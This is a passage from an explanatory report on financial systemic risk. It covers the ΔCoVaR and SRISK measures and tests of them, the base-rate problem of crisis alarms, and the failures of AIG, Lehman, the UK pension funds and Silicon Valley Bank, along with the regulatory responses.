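To estimate this, a researcher collects the weekly returns of the firm and of a portfolio of all financial firms. The firm's own returns give its median loss and its VaR. The researcher then fits a line by quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates the system's average loss for each level of the firm's loss, but quantile regression can estimate the 99th percentile instead. If the slope of that line is βᵢ, then:

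ΔCoVaRᵢ = βᵢ × (VaRᵢ,₉₉ − VaRᵢ,₅₀)

A bank with a VaR of 15 percent, a median loss of zero and a slope of 0.4 would have a ΔCoVaR of 6 percentage points. To compare firms of different sizes, Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the market value of the firm's shares, so this bank would score $3 billion if its shares were worth $50 billion.

Adrian and Brunnermeier used data on 1,823 American financial firms from 1971 to 2013, and let their estimates vary with market conditions such as volatility and the interest rates on risky bonds. A firm's VaR was only loosely related to its ΔCoVaR, so a regulator who looked at each firm's risk in isolation would miss much of what ΔCoVaR captures. But extreme weeks are scarce, and even a firm with data for the whole period has only about 22 in its worst 1 percent.

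The direction of the calculation also matters. A venture capital firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, but its ΔCoVaR is low because its own bad weeks usually come from the particular companies it has backed and are little evidence about the system. The firm scores high if the calculation is reversed to estimate how it fares when the system is in distress. The reversed calculation measures the firm's exposure to a crisis, and it would be a mistake to use it to measure the danger the firm poses.

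ΔCoVaR picks up common exposures as well as spillovers, so a high value does not prove that a firm's distress harms anyone else. Adrian and Brunnermeier accept this and consider it useful. If a large bank splits into ten identical small ones, each has the same percentage ΔCoVaR as the original, so the measure still detects a group of small firms that are dangerous together. It is less helpful for a legal test of whether a named company threatens the system, since any one of the ten might fail harmlessly.

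Ordinary ΔCoVaR also gives poor warning. It was low during the credit boom of 2003 to 2006, as the volatility paradox would suggest. Adrian and Brunnermeier therefore built a forward-looking version, which predicts a firm's ΔCoVaR up to two years ahead from its leverage, maturity mismatch, size and share valuation, and from market conditions. This version was high during the boom. Forecasts made with data to the end of 2006 explained more than a third of the differences between firms' ΔCoVaR during the crisis. Forecasts made in the third quarter of 2008, for one quarter ahead, explained more than 75% of the differences, but the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed before that third quarter ended. Both tests compare forecasts with later values of ΔCoVaR, so they show that the measure is partly predictable, but not that firms with high scores went on to do more damage.

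### SRISK

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, estimate how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − LRMES)W

*D* is the book value of the firm's debt, and *W* is the market value of its shares. *k* is the fraction of assets that a prudent firm would fund with its own capital, which Brownlees and Engle set at 8 percent. LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of market value that the firm would lose on average if the whole market fell by more than 10 percent in a month.

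For example, suppose a bank has debt of 900 and shares worth 100, and that LRMES is 40 percent. Today its assets are worth 1,000, so it needs 80 of capital and has 20 to spare. After the market falls, its shares are worth 60. Brownlees and Engle assume that the bank can't renegotiate its debt, so it still owes 900:

SRISK = 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 0.60 × 100 = 72 − 55.2 = 16.8

The bank has assets of 960 and needs capital of 76.8, but has only 60.

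To estimate LRMES, they model how the volatility of the firm's shares and their correlation with the market change from day to day. They then simulate many possible months, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10 percent, and average the firm's losses across those months. They measure the risk in the system by adding up all firms' shortfalls. Firms with spare capital count as zero, because in a crisis their capital is unlikely to reach the firms that need it.

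The results for some firms were impressive. In the first quarter of 2005, the highest-ranked American firms included the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the investment banks Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. By the end of 2008, four of the five had failed, been sold in distress or come under government control. But before July 2007, Citigroup and the insurer AIG appeared to have enough capital, though they later became two of the largest contributors to the shortfall. Brownlees and Engle acknowledge that the formula omits commitments that don't appear on a firm's balance sheet.

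Total SRISK was less useful as a warning of the crisis. It stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman failed. The rise began as losses on subprime mortgages were becoming apparent, so the measure followed the crisis more than it predicted it. However, Brownlees and Engle found that increases in total SRISK predicted lower industrial production and higher unemployment up to a year later.

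They also tested whether SRISK predicted which firms would need public support. Of 95 firms, 40 drew on Federal Reserve programmes after March 2008. A model using each firm's industry, size, volatility and recent fall in share price explained 18.2 percent of the variation in support, by a standard measure of fit. Adding SRISK raised this to 21.5 percent. The improvement is small, and the SRISK figures date from March 2008, when the crisis was well under way and Bear Stearns had collapsed. Support is also an imperfect measure of need, since it depended partly on the incentives of the government and the firms.

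The choice of *k* matters when the size of the shortfall has legal consequences. In the example, the bank has a shortfall of 16.8 if *k* is 8 percent and 36 if it is 10 percent, but a surplus of 2.4 if it is 6 percent. The ratios of well-managed banks differed by about as much as these values of *k*. Brownlees and Engle put the ratio from 2009 to 2011 at around 10 percent for Wells Fargo and nearer 7 percent for JP Morgan. They report that rankings changed little within a reasonable range of *k*, so the choice matters more for a threshold than for a ranking.

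A note by the Federal Reserve (2020) argues that SRISK is also generally too low, and proposes a version that defines a shortfall differently. The original averages across scenarios, so surpluses in some offset shortfalls in others. If a bank is equally likely to be 30 short or to have 10 to spare, the average is a shortfall of 10, but a rescuer would have to provide 15 on average.

### How much of this is ordinary market risk?

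Benoit and colleagues object that both measures depend heavily on market risk, or systematic risk, which investors have measured for decades. Investors usually measure it with beta, the percentage a share tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. In a simple version of SRISK's model, LRMES is approximately beta times the expected fall in the market. If the market falls by an average of 12 percent in the months that count as a crisis, shares in a bank with a beta of 1.5 should fall by about 18 percent.

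ΔCoVaR simplifies in a similar way. If returns follow a normal distribution, Adrian and Brunnermeier's formula becomes:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = 2.33 × σ × ρᵢ

Here σ is the volatility of the financial system, ρᵢ is the correlation between the firm's returns and the system's, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that marks the worst 1 percent. Because σ is the same for every firm, the percentage measure ranks firms only by correlation. Adrian and Brunnermeier use quantile regression because extreme losses are more common in real returns than in a normal distribution. The example still shows how much of the measure can come from ordinary co-movement.

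Benoit and colleagues therefore warn that it may be dangerous to base regulation on such measures without knowing which risks they capture. The objection is weaker against SRISK, which also depends on debt and size. It would also be weaker if the measures predicted trouble better than beta and VaR do, which researchers can test.

### Predicting bad economic outcomes

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, tested whether each of 19 measures could improve forecasts of unexpectedly bad industrial production over the following quarter. They used US data from 1946 to 2011 and tested a smaller set of measures for Britain and the euro area. The measures included CoVaR and marginal expected shortfall, a precursor of SRISK, usually averaged over the 20 largest financial firms. They focused on the 20th percentile, the level that the economy falls below in one of every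 five quarters, because theory suggests that financial distress makes bad outcomes worse without making good outcomes better.

Many of the measures fitted past data well, but most were no longer reliable when Giglio and colleagues made forecasts for each date using only earlier data. Only the volatility of financial firms' shares and CatFin, a measure based on the firms' VaR, improved forecasts in every region and period tested. When they replaced American industrial production with a broader index of economic activity and its components, only turbulence worked throughout. Turbulence compares the recent movements of financial shares with their long-term pattern.

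Giglio and colleagues got better results by combining all the measures into one index, weighting each by how well it had predicted bad outcomes by itself. The index improved forecasts for several kinds of economic activity. The method of combining them was important, because a regression that included every measure at once fitted past data best but forecast extremely badly.

Brownlees and Engle urge caution about the negative results. By their count, the American data contain only three financial crises, and the tests left out SRISK itself. Giglio and colleagues add that policymakers respond to the same signs of danger. They found that the Federal Reserve was more likely to cut interest rates sharply after the measures rose. If those cuts prevented some recessions, the measures would look like worse predictors than they are. But the same explanation could excuse almost any false alarm, and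 several measures did reach high levels when no recession followed. Success in these tests also doesn't show that a measure can predict a crisis, because the tests concern outcomes that occur one quarter in five, and banking systems collapse far less often.

### Eight old banking panics

*Back to the Future* (Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues, 2018) covers more crises by studying New York banks between 1866 and 1933, a period that includes eight panics, from 1873 to 1933. It uses the banks' share prices and balance sheets to calculate what CoVaR and SRISK would have been before each panic. There was no federal deposit insurance yet, so depositors withdrew their money from banks they thought likely to fail, and the fall in a bank's deposits shows how badly the panic hit it. Brownlees helped invent SRISK, so the study is not an independent test of that measure.

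CoVaR and SRISK both helped to predict which banks would lose deposits, up to six months ahead, even after controlling for size, leverage, volatility, beta and VaR. In six of the eight panics, the rankings were significantly correlated with the losses. These results are the best available answer to the objection that the measures only repeat market risk. Bank size alone correlated with the losses about as strongly, although CoVaR and SRISK added information beyond size. Leverage did not predict which banks would suffer runs. This counts against treating leverage as the most dependable indicator of vulnerability, though these banks failed mainly because they funded illiquid assets with deposits that customers could withdraw.

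The ranking worked during recessions but had little or no power during expansions, when a regulator would most like to act. The test also measures how much a bank suffered, not how much it harmed others. A small bank could lose most of its deposits without endangering anyone. SRISK's predictions of the size of banks' capital shortfalls were also biased, except in the Great Depression.

Predicting the panics themselves was harder. The researchers added up the measures across banks and tested whether changes in the total predicted a system-wide fall in deposits one to three months later. The relationship was statistically significant, but they call the evidence "rather weak", and it again disappeared in expansions. The test used only data from five years before each panic to its end. It left out other periods, such as 1909 to 1914, when a regulator would also have had to avoid false alarms.

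*Backtesting systemic risk measures during historical bank runs*, in an early draft from 2015, called the measures "remarkably useful" for alerting regulators to risky institutions. The published version of 2020 is more cautious. It still says the rankings work, but describes the measures as "only somewhat effective" at predicting crises.

### Credit growth and false alarms

The evidence for warnings is stronger for measures of lending over several years than for measures of recent share prices. Brownlees and Engle cite a study by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor of nearly 200 recessions in different countries, which found that recessions were deeper when financial leverage had risen more beforehand. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues predicted crises themselves rather than the severity of recessions, using data from around the world since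 the Second World War. The probability of a crisis within the next three years was about 40 percent when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three, compared with about 7 percent when neither had.

This large difference contradicts the view that crises come without warning, and it fits the account of risk building up in calm markets. But a 40 percent probability means that no crisis follows within three years in three out of five cases. When one does follow, a three-year window gives little indication of when it will start.

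If crises are rare, even an alarm more accurate than the European Central Bank's early-warning indicator will usually be wrong. Suppose that crises come in 4 percent of years, and that an alarm catches 80 percent of them but also sounds in 20 percent of calm years. In 1,000 years, the results would be:

| | Crisis years | Calm years |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 |
| No alarm | 8 | 768 |

The alarm sounds in 224 years, and in only 32 of them is there a crisis:

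P(crisis | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) ≈ 0.14

Only about one alarm in seven, or 14 percent, is followed by a crisis. Catching every crisis would raise that share only to 17 percent, while reducing false alarms from 20 to 5 percent of calm years would raise it to 40 percent. Researchers who report only how many past crises their indicator caught therefore omit the false alarm rate, which matters more.

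The problem also arises for forecasts of recessions, which are more common than financial crises. *Financial conditions and growth at risk in Italy* (2019) tested a range of financial indicators on the years 2008 to 2012. Models using these indicators predicted Italy's slowdowns to some extent, but their forecasts were volatile and tended to overestimate the likelihood of a recession. The study recommends using the models alongside a broader assessment of systemic risk.

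An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In the example, the probability of a crisis is 4 percent overall, 14 percent after an alarm and 1 percent when there is no alarm. If asking all banks not to pay dividends for a year costs the economy $1 billion and would reduce the losses from a crisis by $10 billion, it is worth doing after an alarm, because the expected saving is $1.4 billion. An alarm that sounds a year or two early counts as false in the table, but banks could use the time to raise capital.

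### Evidence against a single firm

A warning about the whole system can justify a temporary rule for all banks, but a regulator needs a ranking to identify which firm to regulate. Of the three uses, ranking has the best support, though mainly from the old panics and only when conditions are already poor. Warnings have some support, more from credit booms than from CoVaR or SRISK. None of these tests shows that anyone can predict when a crisis will start.

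How far a regulator can rely on a ranking in a legal decision depends on how certain each firm's position is. Danielsson, James and colleagues argue in *Can we prove a bank guilty of creating systemic risk?* (2016) that because higher capital requirements impose costs on a bank, a regulator should ideally prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the bank creates systemic risk. They evaluated two leading models and concluded that estimation error alone prevents a regulator from reliably identifying the riskiest banks. This error comes from having too few extreme observations, and it would remain even if the models measured exactly the right thing.

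Their result is compatible with the evidence from the panics, because a ranking can be right on average across many banks and still be unreliable about any two of them. Suppose that one bank has an estimated ΔCoVaR of 6 and another has 5, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. With no other information, the probability that the first bank has the higher true ΔCoVaR is only about 59 percent. If the legal threshold falls between the two estimates, only the first bank faces stricter rules, despite a roughly 41 percent chance that the second has the higher ΔCoVaR.

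Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is too high a standard here, however. Criminal law uses it to protect the innocent, accepting that some guilty people will go free, but when regulators leave a dangerous bank alone, most of the harm falls on others. A lower standard would help identify banks that score far above the rest, since an error of 3 matters little when one bank scores 20 and the next scores 5. It wouldn't settle cases near the cutoff or solve the problem of causation, because even a precise estimate of ΔCoVaR wouldn't show whether a bank spreads losses or merely shares them.

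Adrian and Brunnermeier recommend ΔCoVaR as an analytical tool but advise against using it as an explicit regulatory target or to set taxes on systemic risk. A regulator could use it to decide which firms to investigate, then examine their debts, derivatives and funding to work out who would lose money if they failed. The G-SIB score, which regulators use to identify the most important global banks, similarly relies on characteristics that banks report rather than on share prices.

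Regulators could also avoid singling firms out. In an earlier paper, *Dealing with systematic risk when we measure it badly* (2012), Danielsson and his co-authors show that a regulator who measures banks' contributions badly does best with a simple limit on leverage. Leverage may not have predicted which New York banks would suffer runs, but the limit doesn't depend on that prediction. It gives every bank more capital to absorb losses, including banks whose danger the regulator has missed.

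## What have regulators recognised only after a failure?

Three times since 2007, American or British authorities have had to treat institutions or funds as a danger to the whole financial system, though they had not classed them as one beforehand. In September 2008 these were the insurer AIG and, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a type of savings fund. In September 2022 they were British pension funds, and in March 2023 a Californian bank that served technology companies. Official inquiries have since established much of what officials knew in each case, but it is harder to say what they should have concluded from it.

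### AIG and Lehman Brothers in 2008

By early 2007 American house prices were falling, and more people with poor credit records were missing payments on their subprime mortgages. In March Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the effect on the wider economy seemed "likely to be contained". In July he mentioned estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion in losses. His conclusion was not foolish, because the American stock market can lose that much in a day without endangering a bank. But the total mattered less than who would bear the losses and how much they had borrowed, and nobody had that information in one place.

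AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults, on about $79 billion of securities backed largely by mortgages. Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if the securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, even if no borrower had defaulted. If a security worth $100 fell to $80, the buyer could demand up to $20. Goldman Sachs asked for $1.8 billion in July 2007, so some people at AIG knew of the problem more than a year before the government rescued the company.

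The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small agency that oversaw savings banks, supervised the whole AIG group because AIG owned one. The agency's former director told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the crisis, that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on the swaps.

By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised Lehman under a voluntary programme, and the bank was widely watched after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly failed in March 2008. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy court's examiner, reported that New York Fed staff had tested on paper whether Lehman could survive a run like the one on Bear Stearns, and that Lehman had failed the test.

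Officials let Lehman Brothers fail, and it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with more than $600 billion in assets. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists money market funds among the first to suffer directly. These funds lend for short periods and promise savers that each share will stay worth $1. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. The loss pushed its shares below $1, and investors then pulled money out of other funds too. Meanwhile, rating agencies downgraded the insurance group AIG, which could not meet the demands for collateral that followed. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September, and three days later the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, which few officials had regarded as fragile.

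### British pension funds in 2022

Many British employers promise their staff a fixed pension. When interest rates fall, a pension scheme needs more money today to pay the same pensions later, so schemes protect themselves by buying long-term government bonds, called gilts, which gain value when rates fall. Many schemes borrowed money to buy enough gilts, usually through specialised funds. The practice is called liability-driven investment (LDI).

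Suppose such a fund holds £100 of gilts, bought with £40 of its own money and £60 of loans. If interest rates on long gilts rise by one percentage point, the gilts may lose a fifth of their value. The fund then has £80 of gilts and still owes £60, so its own money has halved to £20, and the ratio of its assets to its own money has risen from 2.5 to 4. To return the ratio to 2.5, it must sell £30 of gilts, more than a third of what remains. If many funds do this at once, gilt prices fall further and they all have to sell again.

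In 2018 the Bank of England had examined borrowing outside the banking system and identified pension funds' borrowing as a vulnerability to monitor. But the authorities classed pension schemes as long-term investors, and the Pensions Regulator's main concern was whether each scheme could pay its members. Most of the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg and supervised there.

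On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The Bank of England later told Parliament that long-term gilt yields rose more than twice as much over four days as in any other four-day period since 2000. Fund managers warned the Bank that many liability-driven investment (LDI) funds would soon owe more than they owned. On 28 September the Bank declared a "material risk to UK financial stability" and began buying long-dated gilts. It bought £19.3 billion of them over 13 working days and had sold them all at a profit by January 2023.

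Pension schemes as a group were solvent. Higher interest rates had reduced the cost of their future pensions by more than their assets had fallen, so most were better funded than before, but they lacked the cash they needed within days. A supervisor who checked whether each scheme could pay pensions in 2040 would have found nothing wrong. The breakdown was in the gilt market, where banks and insurers also go for safe assets. Afterwards, the Bank advised that LDI funds should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points.

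### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took most of its deposits from technology companies and their investors. Money for start-ups was plentiful from 2019 to 2021, and the bank tripled in size. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. A bank can avoid that loss by keeping its bonds until they mature, but only if its depositors stay. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

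Supervisors had already recorded much of this. In a joint examination in March 2019, federal and state examiners noted that SVB's funding was concentrated and might prove volatile at short notice. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review lists further signs. SVB had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would stay. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough cash to survive a period of stress, then adopted milder assumptions. In mid-February 2023 staff briefed the Fed's board on rising interest rates and named SVB as a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

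Supervisors rated the management of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and its liquidity strong as late as May 2021. SVB's funding looked stable partly because one of their standard measures was the share of assets funded by "core" deposits, a category that excluded some volatile kinds of deposit but included large uninsured accounts. The FDIC keeps a list of problem banks, but the Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress, worked out from the reported assets that SVB could not have been on it at the end of 2022. The law also did not class SVB with the banks whose failure would threaten others. SVB had $212 billion in assets, and supporters of a 2018 law that relaxed the rules had argued that banks with less than $250 billion posed little systemic risk.

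On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Clothilde Hewlett, California's financial regulator, testified that the bank ended that day with a negative cash balance of about $958 million (Hewlett, 2023). Withdrawal requests for another $100 billion were pending on the morning of 10 March, when her department closed the bank. By comparison, depositors withdrew $19 billion over 16 days from Washington Mutual as it was failing in 2008.

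That afternoon *Fortune* published *SVB's collapse could lead to 'contagion' among regional banks* (Daniel, 2023), in which experts expected trouble at similar banks but saw no systemic risk to the entire financial system. Two days later, on a Sunday, the authorities used a legal exception for systemic risk to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank of New York, which had just failed as well.

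The experts and the officials may have disagreed less about the facts than about what "systemic" means. SVB did not owe other banks enough to bring them down. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* attributes the systemic risk to contagion, the fear that runs would spread, rather than to interconnectedness. FCIC staff had already listed this kind of loss of confidence in similar institutions as one of regulators' reasons for rescuing firms. Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2023) found that mid-sized banks suffered most at first, but that the damage later spread to nearly all banks except the largest. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, conceded in his covering letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review that the Fed's method of sorting banks had not accounted for this.

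### The systemic risk exception

The exception lets officials waive the 1991 rule that the FDIC must deal with failed banks at the lowest cost. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must recommend it before the Treasury secretary decides. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024), the secretary must determine that the cheapest solution "would have serious adverse effects on economic conditions or financial stability" and that the proposed help would avoid or reduce those effects.

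Serious harm to the economy is enough to meet this standard, because of the word "or". Unlike the definitions of systemic risk that academics and the G20's advisers proposed, it does not require a chain of failures or the breakdown of a system. Officials also do not have to decide whether the bank itself is systemically important. They compare a course of action in which uninsured creditors take losses with one in which they do not. In March 2023 officials could make that comparison while runs were in progress at several banks, but nobody classifying SVB in 2021 could have had that evidence.

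Nobody used the exception for 17 years. The FDIC dates the first use to 29 September 2008, after what it calls "Wachovia Weekend", and regards that use as a precedent for the government's later responses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review every use. There had been three by the time GAO published *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2010).

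| Date | Who received protection | What officials authorised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | Wachovia | FDIC support for a purchase by Citigroup | Wells Fargo bought the bank without that support |
| October 2008 | Banks across the industry | Guarantees of new bank debt and some uninsured deposits | Fees from the banks exceeded the losses |
| November 2008 | Citigroup | Public sharing of losses on about $300 billion of assets | The guarantee ended in 2009 without a payout |
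| March 2023 | SVB and Signature | Protection of all deposits | The FDIC's fund took the losses and charged banks for them |

AIG is absent because the exception covers only insured banks. The Fed rescued it under a separate power to lend in emergencies. Regulators stretched the exception in October 2008 to provide an industry-wide guarantee, which helped many banks that were not failing. Congress narrowed the exception in 2010, and it now applies only to a bank that the FDIC has already taken over.

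The FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion, then lowered the figure to $16.1 billion in May 2023, according to the Federal Reserve OIG. The FDIC estimated the combined cost of the SVB and Signature failures at $18.5 billion, including about $15.8 billion for covering uninsured deposits, according to Compliance Alliance, an advisory firm for banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) gives a later figure of $16.7 billion for covering uninsured deposits. Banks covered this cost through a special charge. The FDIC based the charge on each bank's uninsured deposits and exempted the first $5 billion, so large banks paid nearly all of it. SVB's shareholders received no protection.

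A recent law expands the reviews that follow a bank failure. The failed bank's regulator must report to Congress on how it supervised the bank, and the GAO must examine more than it did before.

### Missing signs and hindsight

In AIG's case, the crucial warning sign was not visible, at least to the supervisor who needed it. The Bank of England had seen that the pension funds were vulnerable, but not how large a shock could be. There were many warning signs at SVB, but supervisors were slow to act on them.

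When SVB failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors downgraded it in August 2022, for the first time since 2017, then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make it correct its weaknesses. The bank failed before they delivered it. Staff told the Federal Reserve review that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, so they collected more evidence before acting. Bruce Tuckman, in a volume by Acharya, Cecchetti and colleagues, blames failures to detect and punish far more than the relaxation of the rules in 2019. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) likewise said supervisors knew SVB was breaking standards that did apply to it, and did not enforce them.

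These accounts all come from people who knew the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war, told some of them the result, and asked them all how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had been told the result rated it as more likely than the others did. This effect is called hindsight bias, and people usually don't notice it in themselves.

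The list of 31 findings shows how hindsight can affect which warnings stand out. A reader who knows how SVB failed looks first at the six findings on liquidity from November 2021 and the one on interest rate models from November 2022. But about half of the list concerns computer systems, data protection and outside suppliers, so someone reading it in January 2023 might reasonably have concluded that SVB was at risk of being hacked.

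Soon after the failure, Erica Jiang and her co-authors calculated that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecognised losses than SVB, relative to their assets. Most of those banks survived. SVB was much more unusual in having both large losses and so many uninsured depositors. The inspector general thinks that supervisors, like the bank's managers, assumed loyalty would keep these depositors at the bank.

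Hindsight can't explain everything, however, because documents written before the run record the failed cash tests, the 2019 examination and the February 2023 briefing. In one of those tests, SVB's shortfall also violated the Fed's liquidity regulation. The violation should have led to an order to fix it at once, but both the bank and its supervisors described it as an "operational" matter. Supervisors could have enforced the regulation without foreseeing a run.

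The same complaint had come up before. After 2008, an internal Fed review that was never formally completed found that supervisors had identified deficiencies but had not always demanded swift correction. In 2011 the Fed's inspector general studied 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had seen the main risks but acted too late, according to the Fed's conclusions on SVB. This makes it less likely that SVB was just bad luck. But none of these inquiries counted the banks that received similar findings, were left alone and did fine. Without that count, a supervisor can't know how well a serious finding predicts failure.

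Almost all the evidence on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) concerns the danger to the bank itself. The Fed's review left out the work on financial stability and the systemic factors that, in its words, "proved critical" after the failure. It is therefore possible to show that supervisors should have known SVB might fail, but much harder to show that they should have foreseen its failure would frighten depositors in other states.

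### What a rescue hides

As with LTCM, nobody can know what would have happened if officials had not stepped in. GAO's *Federal Agency Efforts to Identify and Mitigate Systemic Risk* (2025) reviewed the March 2023 decision to protect depositors at two banks and concluded that it "likely prevented further instability", as ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2025) reports. The Fed announced a new lending programme for banks on the same day and had lent about $74 billion through it by 19 April, so even if the panic had stopped at once, nobody could have said which measure stopped it. Another large bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May, which suggests that the danger was real and that protecting depositors at two banks did not remove it.

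Lehman is the closest case to a test, because officials let it fail and a panic followed. The panic supports their later caution, but this is only one case, and AIG was in trouble before Lehman filed for bankruptcy. Wachovia is evidence against that caution. Officials declared that resolving it at the least cost to the FDIC would do serious harm, and four days later Wells Fargo offered to buy the whole bank without FDIC support. The exception to the least-cost rule may have been unnecessary, or it may have kept Wachovia open long enough for Wells Fargo to make its offer. A recent change in tax rules had also made the purchase more attractive.

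Officials who face this uncertainty have good reason to intervene. If a banking panic would cost the economy $500 billion, spending $16.7 billion to protect depositors is worthwhile as long as it reduces the probability of a panic by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Even this overstates the cost, because most of the money is a transfer from banks to depositors who would otherwise have lost it. The calculation favours a rescue in almost any banking scare, but it omits how the rescue affects people's behaviour afterwards.

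### The case for planning to contain failures

Anabtawi and Schwarcz argue that regulators should accept that some failures will happen and prepare for them. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in high-risk technologies such as nuclear power. Perrow called an accident "normal" if the structure of a system makes it inevitable, however rare it is. Such systems have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts affect one another in sequences that nobody expects or can follow, and tight coupling, meaning that a disturbance in one part reaches others almost at once. Anabtawi and Schwarcz find both in finance, where firms don't know what others hold and a forced sale in one place lowers prices everywhere.

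They also argue that legislators tighten financial rules after a crisis, when the public is angry, and that the industry gets the rules loosened as memories fade. A country that relies on prevention alone will therefore tend to have the weakest safeguards after a long calm.

Anabtawi and Schwarcz divide the remedies into two groups. Safety nets absorb losses at a failing firm or in a failing market. The Bank of England's gilt purchases were a safety net for a market. They were brief, and the Bank later sold the gilts at a profit, which shows that a safety net need not be expensive. The other remedies slow the spread of losses. For example, a bank can issue debt that turns into shares when it gets into trouble, which reduces what it owes, or it can plan how to wind itself up. Some researchers want measures that take effect automatically at a tipping point, so that lobbying and hesitation can't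 delay them. Anabtawi and Schwarcz are less sure, because a mechanism that starts too early interferes with a healthy market and the right moment is hard to calculate. They still prefer planned measures to improvised ones, which they expect to be badly designed or badly timed.

They argue that regulators should still use prevention, and should rely on it more when they can model the system well, have the powers to control the important activities, and can use those powers without much waste or evasion. By that test, SVB is a poor example of a normal accident, because its supervisors understood how a bank that funds long-term bonds with deposits works and had the power to act. The case for containment is stronger for the gilt market, where the danger came from many funds each behaving sensibly, and for what happened to other banks after SVB failed.

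The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Uninsured creditors normally have reason to watch a bank and to charge more, or leave, if it looks weak. If they expect a rescue, they stop watching, and the bank can borrow cheaply even if its managers take larger risks. GAO raised this concern about the protection of all deposits in 2023, as it had about the rescues of 2008. Anabtawi and Schwarcz note that regulators, too, could become lax if they expect someone to contain the consequences of their mistakes.

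It is hard to tell how much past rescues make depositors less careful. SVB's uninsured depositors had no promise of rescue, yet they did little to restrain the bank while it grew, and then most of them tried to leave within two days. But some may have stayed so long because they remembered the rescues of 2008, and depositors at other banks now have a more recent example.

Anabtawi and Schwarcz propose three ways to limit the damage, each with a weakness. The authorities can refuse to say in advance whom they would help, but creditors of the very largest firms will guess correctly. They can impose a partial loss, or haircut, on creditors of a rescued firm. This would give depositors a reason to be careful, but in March 2023 officials feared that the prospect of losses on uninsured deposits would cause more runs. Or the authorities can make firms pay for protection beforehand, according to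 the risk each poses to the system. This would reduce moral hazard most directly, because a riskier firm would pay more while it was still healthy. Banks paid the charge for 2023 only after the failures, and SVB never paid it. To charge firms in advance, however, an authority has to decide which are systemic before any of them fails.

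## What do thresholds and designations achieve in finance?

Financial authorities have three ways to decide in advance which firms need stricter rules. Legislators can set an asset threshold in law, and the rules apply to every bank above it. Regulators can score banks on a published set of characteristics and require more capital as the score rises. Or a council can study a single company and vote on whether its failure would threaten the financial system. These methods differ in how well a firm can predict the outcome, how easily it can avoid the stricter rules without becoming safer, and how likely it is to win if it sues.

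### Asset thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set its main threshold for banks at $50 billion in assets. Banking groups above it had to meet "enhanced prudential standards", which included tougher capital and liquidity rules, stress tests, and plans for winding themselves up. Congress used size as a proxy for systemic risk, so it did not need to define the term. It also meant a bank could tell from its own balance sheet whether the rules applied.

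The figure soon had few defenders. It put regional lenders in the same class as JPMorgan Chase, which was about forty times as large as the smallest of them. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, later called the figure a mistake. Critics argued that the rules' costs to regional banks outweighed their benefits, that the failure of one such bank would not endanger the system, and that banks just below the threshold had a reason to stop growing. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, because inflation and ordinary growth push more banks above it each year.

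In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets. It released banks with less than $100 billion from nearly all of the enhanced standards. For banks in between, it left the decision to the Federal Reserve, which could apply a standard if it judged that appropriate for financial stability or for the safety of the bank.

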